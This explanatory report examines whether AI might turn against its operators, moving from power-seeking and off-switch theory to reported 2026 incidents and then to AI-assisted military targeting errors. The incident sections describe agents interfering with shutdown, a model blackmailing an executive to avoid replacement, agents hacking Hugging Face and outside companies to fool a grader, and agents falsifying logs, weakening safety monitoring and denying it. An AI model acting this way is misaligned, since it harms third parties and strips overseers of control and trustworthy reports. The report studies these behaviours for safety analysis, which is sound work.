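Hamilton's drone has a single scoring rule, chosen to suit the story. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what is best for an agent across many possible scoring rules in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent's action at each step sets the probability of moving to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

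The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states and stay there. One is "off", and in the other three the agent is switched on and doing different things. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the largest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should avoid shutdown. With a thousand such states, it should avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of the arrangements.

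Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with the right symmetries. Whenever a set of rewards favours the branch with fewer options, swapping rewards between states produces a set that favours the branch with more options. In their Pac-Man example, a dead player can do nothing further, so under most ways of scoring the game it is best not to die straight away.

They also gave power a definition, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

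POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over the reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state that it can never leave has a power of 2/3.

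These results concern perfect agents in finite worlds that they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues caution that most real tasks are only partly observable, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. "Most" in these results counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't pick rewards at random, so the figure of 18 in 24 is not the probability that a real system would resist shutdown.

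*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a sum of rewards collected over time, and a lot about the situations an agent faces. The paper still defends a more general version of the claim. Clark reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to agents that learn a goal in training, but had to assume that training produces such a goal.

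The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory and reached a weaker result. He found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but not towards survival. Clark quotes him as giving no better than even odds that the agent would act to promote its survival. Clark replies that random desires are irrelevant, because an agent that is shut down on the second day can't achieve a goal that takes a week.

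The theorems show that avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for an agent with no survival instinct, but they don't establish how often training will produce such an agent.

### A machine with a reason to defer

The drone's trainers could give it 10 points for every veto it obeys. It would then score 100 with or without the operator, so it would have no reason to attack the tower, but no reason to protect it either. It could also earn extra points by proposing targets it expects the operator to veto, such as school buses. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), earlier work on the shutdown problem also only made machines indifferent to being switched off. The paper instead proposes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human, is unsure what that is, and treats the human's use of the off switch as information about it.

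In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to stop it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot defers and the human knows the action's true value, she allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone, even without a list of forbidden tricks.

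The robot has less reason to defer if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 8 − 12e, so deferring is the better choice only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the robot puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99, acting yields 9.7, and deferring is better only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

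Other failures have nothing to do with human mistakes. If the robot has another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. A robot that is too unsure of what the human wants is also less useful, because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. Most importantly, the game assumes that developers have already given the robot the aim of serving the human. A drone that aims only to collect points doesn't have that aim, even if it is unsure which targets will earn them.

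### Does the argument fit real systems?

Most weapon software recognises images and doesn't plan, which is a good reason not to expect the drones now flying in Ukraine to turn on their operators. A program that labels vehicles doesn't represent its operator's role, let alone what would happen if a communication tower fell. Even a drone trained by trial and error could learn to attack its operator, as in Hamilton's story, only if the simulator included an operator it could kill. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the planning software that the Pentagon's network of agents may connect to the weapons.

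Developers train models to follow instructions by rewarding them when they do and correcting them when they don't. This selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour, so training may not produce the obedience many people expect. A system that values obedience would get the same score as one that obeys only to avoid retraining. Bostrom warned that the second kind would cooperate only as long as this served its goal.

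Thorstad answers that the known cases of badly wrong goals come mostly from very simple systems, and that broad training leaves less room for such errors. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old fear that a machine would take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system will act, because a system can describe the right action in a conversation and do something else during a long task. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers could presumably have explained why break-ins are wrong.

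It is also unclear whether language models have stable goals, since the same model can play a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next. Omohundro expected capable systems to become more consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, so if it can modify itself, it has a reason to remove the inconsistency. Bostrom was more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Some researchers even hope to use gaps in an agent's preferences. Clark notes that Thornley's shutdown proposal deliberately leaves an agent with no ranking between some outcomes, so Clark's argument doesn't apply to such an agent.

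Doubt about whether an AI would keep a stable goal is a much stronger objection to the takeover scenario than to the runaway cyber agent scenario. A runaway cyber agent needs to pursue its task only for as long as the attack lasts, which could be an afternoon. A takeover would require consistent effort over months or years, possibly by many copies that all had to keep the same goal.

A final objection is that the argument projects human drives onto machines. In a 2019 article called "Don't Fear the Terminator", the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, which machines have not gone through. Bostrom agrees that machines need not have human urges. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives", and observed that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. Omohundro (2007) used the word in *The Basic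 AI Drives* to mean only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The swapping of rewards in Turner and colleagues' proof doesn't involve emotions either.

The objection therefore works against the film, but not against the more careful versions of the argument. Sceptics can still point out that Omohundro's definition allows for developers to try to counteract these tendencies, and nothing in the theory shows that such attempts must fail.

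### Does military use make misalignment more likely?

The theory gives some reasons to think an AI might work against its commanders, but they are inferences, not measurements. One is that armed forces may deliberately ask for behaviour that Omohundro's chess robot would have had to work out for itself. They want weapons that survive, operate without contact with their base, hide from the enemy and resist enemy attempts to disable them. Such a weapon has to distinguish its own commander's stop order from a forgery. If it learns to treat all interference as hostile, it may mistake the real order for a forged one.

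War is also especially likely to expose goals that a system has learned incorrectly, because the enemy tries to create situations the developers did not foresee, using decoys, disguises and false signals. A drone trained to hunt tanks on an exercise range might instead have learned to hunt something that appeared alongside them there, such as tracks in wet ground.

The off-switch game also suggests that a drone has less reason to defer when its operator is more likely to make mistakes or its target may escape while it waits. An operator with four seconds and a blurred picture will make many more mistakes than the all-knowing human in the example. Designers under pressure to build faster weapons may respond by giving operators fewer chances to intervene, and Hegseth has already argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

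Armed forces also have strong reasons to prevent misalignment, because they depend on discipline and commanders don't want drones that might attack their own crews. They can also test weapons before issuing them. Most autonomous weapons have narrow tasks that last for minutes, so they have little opportunity to pursue an instrumental goal. If the same language model plans both air strikes and civilian deliveries, it probably has much the same flaws in both jobs.

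Military use therefore seems likely to increase the harm from misalignment more than its probability. The main exception would be a general-purpose planning system whose developers rewarded it for deceiving opponents, surviving and resisting shutdown. They would be directly training the behaviour that Omohundro feared would emerge by itself, and relying on the system to use it only against the enemy.

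## Have real AI systems disobeyed the people running them?

Yes, in 2026 AI agents went beyond the tasks people had set them and attacked real companies and individuals over the internet. They were general-purpose agents being tested or doing office work, and none was a weapon or controlled one. Earlier evidence came mostly from staged experiments, which critics had good reasons to doubt.

### The experiments of 2025

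In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let themselves be switched off. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, a notice warned that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

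Critics replied that the instructions were ambiguous because the model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reworded the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, and the interference stopped. Palisade then tried clearer wording on more models and found that some still interfered. The effect of wording weakens the most alarming interpretation, that the models have a fixed drive to survive, because such a drive should not depend so much on phrasing. But a shutdown that works only when the instructions are well worded is still unreliable.

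A month later Anthropic published an experiment in which a model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Models from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do harm, including, in extreme scenarios, taking actions that could lead to a death. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from the study, including Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such case in real use.

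Critics called the scenarios contrived. The model learned the secret at the same time as the threat and had few other ways to save itself, so it might simply have been completing the story. To check this, Anthropic sorted Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it described the scenario as real and in under 7 per cent of those where it called it a test. This suggests that the model was not just playing along, although what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

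Tests with less dramatic scenarios gave less alarming results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and found no confirmed cases. By that spring it was reasonable to think that models misbehaved mainly when researchers put them in scenarios written to prompt it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

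On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a set of tests that included ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet. It left its usual safety filters off to measure the agents' full ability.

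Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service meant for downloading software, and it asked for help. The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

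Within hours these agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted their answers then, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them therefore began trying to deceive the grader. Some searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, for clues about how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details that users had left exposed online. The next day another discovery gave the agents a way into the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

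OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The attack did nothing for anyone's score.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also compromised four accounts at four other companies, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

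The agents' reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts, shows that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One noted that it fell outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to take part. One agent had a key that could have deleted running servers and decided on ethical grounds not to delete them, but carried on with the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

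People could have stopped this much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. The company says its present monitoring software, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

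The outside investigation was also limited. OpenAI set the dates, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. The investigators spent six days on its premises and could not run the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that its analysis often favoured the agents it was reading about. Their counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than their findings about motives.

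### Attacks during other tests

Two more disclosures followed within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access to download tools and also ran them with the safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), between 25 and 28 July agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

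In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases the model had failed only because people were vigilant. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of discovering the problem.

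Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. An evaluation partner had built all the tests involved. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but somebody had configured the tests wrongly and they did. Anthropic (2026) describes what the models did with it:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database.
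- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other parties' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic had called the first three closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers edited what Mythos 5 could see and reran it from points partway through the attack. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had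 interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns of that episode.

When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the attack one at a time, without what had come before, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. AISI could not yet say when the agent in its own incident had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test.

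"Disobeyed" fits some of these cases better than others. OpenAI's agents did what ExploitGym's instructions had ruled out. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that AISI never told its agents to stay off the internet. AISI also never told them to leave strangers alone, and Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. A human contractor would not need to be told, and AISI had assumed that the models wouldn't either.

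### How common is it?

Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's largest search started with 481 million transcripts and found no incident as serious as the four it had already identified, which suggests that such attacks are rare. But its first search had missed one of those four, and Anthropic could only search for behaviour it had thought of.

Lesser misconduct is more common, and some of it happens outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, nearly all published by Anthropic, and METR believes most occurred during real use. OpenAI also described earlier cases from its own research. On 26 May, for example, agents found login details that six Hugging Face users had left exposed and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that independent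 researchers have traced further unauthorised visits and posts to agents that seem to be OpenAI's.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are closer to the Skynet story, because they involve the means by which people control AI. ABC News reported that AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

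Newer models behave better in tests. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, including a hacking task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. In that task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Part of this improvement may be an illusion, because models sometimes suspect that they are in a test and may behave better when they do. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, privately considered the possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often when a scenario involved resisting shutdown, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The suspicion can also make models behave worse in a test than they would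 elsewhere. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. The fall from about 80 to about 30 per cent is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how these models would behave outside a test.

### Why did they do it?

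The agents at Hugging Face collected passwords and administrator rights, and they set up a base outside OpenAI for further attacks. This resembles the power-seeking that Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. Wijk and colleagues had software classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 66 expressed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or passwords. But 97 wanted the grader's code or information about it, and they seem to have sought access mainly for that purpose. One of the main organisers appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to its own task. Some agents waited when their passwords stopped working.

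The agents also gave up their own runs surprisingly easily. To learn about the grader, they persuaded one another to try experiments that could crash a run or end it early. One agent hesitated to throw away its remaining computing time, but apparently went ahead after another pressed it to honour its commitment. Many of the volunteers believed their own tasks could no longer succeed, so they had less to give up. Even so, their willingness is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. The record supports the premise that resources are useful for almost any goal, but gives much less support to the idea that these agents wanted power for its own sake or would have kept pursuing it after the test.

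Over-persistence explains more of the behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents given longer to work were more likely to join the board. In AISI's test, an error in setting up the prompt led some agents to believe wrongly that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Persistence also can't explain why agents that already had their flags kept working for days.

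They kept going because they expected a grader to reject the flags, which suggests that the way developers train these models played a part. During training, a model receives a reward when its work passes a check, whether or not it did the work as intended. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had the same scoring problem, and OpenAI found a real case. An agent asked to recreate a program instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model.

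Concern about passing the test also explains why some agents altered the records of their own actions to mislead the grader but seldom showed any interest in deceiving people. These agents left their intentions in their reasoning, where any human reader could find them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain false entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could see. However, reward doesn't explain why many agents helped others at no benefit to themselves. OpenAI thinks they carried this over from training in which agents work as a team.

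The last possible explanation is role-play, which critics had also suggested for the blackmail experiments. It may have started some of this behaviour, but it is a poor explanation for why the behaviour continued. A hacking contest invites a model to act like a hacker, and Mythos 5 insisted that its surroundings were simulated. But Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

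The best-supported explanation is that training taught these agents to keep trying until they passed and gave them only weak reasons to stop. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned exercises in its own four incidents. This is a narrower problem than an AI that wants to rule, although the agents' narrow aims did little to protect Hugging Face. Developers also have a clearer idea of how to work on this kind of problem. OpenAI, for example, is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

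### What carries over to armed forces and police?

Little of this evidence applies to the weapons now in use, most of which don't plan. The incidents are relevant to the language-model agents that armed forces are starting to use for planning and battle management, such as the network the Pentagon announced in June. Any prediction of how these agents would behave is an inference, because the evidence comes from other settings.

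The agents' readiness to take orders from one another is probably the most worrying finding for an army. One agent at Hugging Face had stopped because it recognised that running code on the company's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A chain of command depends on knowing who may give which order. If planning agents treat any confident message on a shared network as an order, an enemy could exploit this, and an ordinary mistake could also trigger unauthorised action.

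Mythos 5's confusion about what was real could also be dangerous in military use. Armed forces train constantly in simulations, and a planning agent would probably spend far more time in exercises than in war. If it took ambiguous evidence to mean that it was in an exercise, it could recommend real strikes as if they had no consequences. Supervisors might not notice in time. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program missed the attack because it followed the model's reasoning in wrongly treating the environment as simulated.

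Commanders also give orders that can't be carried out, often without knowing it. A supply agent told to get fuel to a unit by dawn, when none is available, is in much the same position as an agent given an unsolvable task. It might take the fuel from a hospital's reserve or report a delivery that never happened. False reports would be especially dangerous because officers who supervise a system mostly see what it reports.

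None of these incidents involved police work. The nearest parallel is the case in which Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a maintainer. An agent gathering evidence for detectives might similarly invent a witness if it could not find what they had asked for, and that could send officers to an innocent person's home.

Some of the conditions behind the worst incidents may not apply to a deployed system. The developers and AISI had deliberately switched off safety filters and told the agents to hack something. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. A military customer could keep such protections or build stricter ones. It could also remove them, since they might stop a system from attacking enemy networks, and the Pentagon has already fought one supplier over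 limits on use.

The people in charge regained control each time. AISI ended its runs within an hour, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. They had that time because the targets were servers and code. An agent advising on missile defence might do its damage before anyone read the first alert.

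## Could an AI error start a war?

An AI error could help start a war even if the AI disobeyed no one. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot made a mistake about a ship's cargo, and people who read and believed its conclusion ordered preparations for an armed American operation against a Chinese vessel.

### The Chinese ship

The case became public on 18 September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described it for CNN. Pieced together from CNN's reporting, the sequence was this:

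1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, produced intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepts and concluded, wrongly, that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
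4. The report circulated across the US military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped.

The third step may have done as much damage as the second. Military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An officer might have doubted the claim in a chat window, but in the standard format it looked like the work of a trained analyst who had weighed the sources.

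CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The chatbot may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The difference between government and commercial tools may be small, since a former official told CNN that the government's own are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark that Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats. Accounts also conflict on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it, while Ynetnews says the system itself combined it with public sources. Nobody has explained what made officials look again, so we can't tell whether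 a routine safeguard worked or somebody happened to be suspicious.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people described the preparations to CNN, but only two mentioned the boarding party, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Neither the command in Hawaii nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's questions.

One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about a boarding that never took place. In a precedent from 1993 that involved no AI, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody fired. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than a negotiated search, because the crew might have resisted.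 Even so, a fight on deck would have led to war only after several more decisions in both Beijing and Washington. False intelligence is most dangerous when leaders are already inclined to fight, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons that did not exist.

### Why a person in the loop may not catch the error

Several people were in the loop in the ship case, and most of them missed the error. One likely reason is automation bias, which psychologists have long studied. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something wrong, most followed it, even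 though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The study tested students in a laboratory, but the record of officers is not obviously better.

An accurate aid makes this worse. If software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who carefully checks every case will find no error in 98 of them, while a colleague who approves everything looks just as competent and finishes sooner. The reviewer may also have nothing to check the software's conclusion against except the screen that displays it.

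The Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq after falsely detecting missiles. On 23 March 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification signal was not working. The American crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both men on board. On 2 April, the system reported another missile that wasn't there. According to Paul Scharre, who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, the crew were told to ready their launchers and did not intend to fire yet. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

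The crew in April misunderstood what the computer would do next, more than they deferred to its judgement. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed to the scale of the war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

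The length of the list was a problem for the people reviewing targets from Israel's Lavender program, which scores people as possible militants. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the Gaza war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to check that the target was a man. Abraham wrote that the officers knew that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to militant groups. Applied to the whole list, that would be some 3,700 people, though Israel did not attack everyone on it.

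The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its analysts make independent checks. Both accounts could be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war.

American intelligence faced some of the same pressures in 2026. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was pushing analysts to produce reports faster. Outlook India reported that another source saw "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Experience with AI may matter more than age. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft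 with advice from a person or an AI. They found that people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew nothing about it were warier.

However, automation bias can't fully explain the ship case. Officers who didn't know a chatbot had written the report were trusting a colleague, which is normally reasonable, rather than deferring to a machine.

### The school at Minab

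AI's contribution to the worst American targeting error of the Iran war is harder to determine. On 28 February 2026, the war's first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Trump administration has not publicly accepted responsibility, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the American investigation had found the United States responsible.

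The best-supported cause of the strike is an outdated record, and none of the failures behind it required AI. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Senior officers had also ignored repeated warnings to re-check outdated intelligence, according to sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school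 strike* (2026).

Officials told Bloomberg that the site was later entered into Maven, the AI targeting software, with its old classification, and that Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it.

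Nobody has established that an AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes. It is also not known whether Maven raised the site's priority or merely passed on an entry from an old list, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that the compound had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's later account agrees that the record was bad, but the two differ on whether faith in the software made people less likely to notice it.

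In March, officials told the New York Times that the incident was ultimately "human error," whatever the investigation found about AI, Futurism reported. Even if that settles who is responsible, it doesn't explain what caused the error. Cuts had also left Central Command with one specialist in preventing civilian harm, down from ten, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs, according to The Decoder.

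According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but their report had apparently not come out by early December. The evidence so far is much stronger for AI playing a contributing role, through speed and misplaced trust, than for AI making the decision itself.

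The war had already begun when the missiles hit Minab, so this error could not have started it. An error of the same kind could draw in another country. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after US databases failed to record that the embassy had moved. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, but the two governments did not go to war.

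### From flash crash to flash war

The errors at sea and in Minab unfolded at the pace of office work. Scharre worries about errors that unfold too quickly for people to follow, and he uses the stock market as his model.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by hundreds of points in minutes and then largely recovered. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a program that an investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts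 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Economists still argue about what set off the crash, and prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to it with fake orders. The feedback between the programs is the part relevant to the analogy.

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre calls an accidental military escalation at machine speed a "flash war". Suppose two countries, Upland and Lowland, face each other across a river, each with 60 armed drones. Both have set a rule to send two drones against the attackers for every drone that attacks. A gust blows one Upland drone over the river.

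| Time after the gust | What happens | Upland drones sent | Lowland drones sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Lowland's software classifies the stray as an attacker | 1 | 0 |
| 30 seconds | Lowland sends 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | Upland sends 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 90 seconds | Lowland sends 8 | 5 | 10 |
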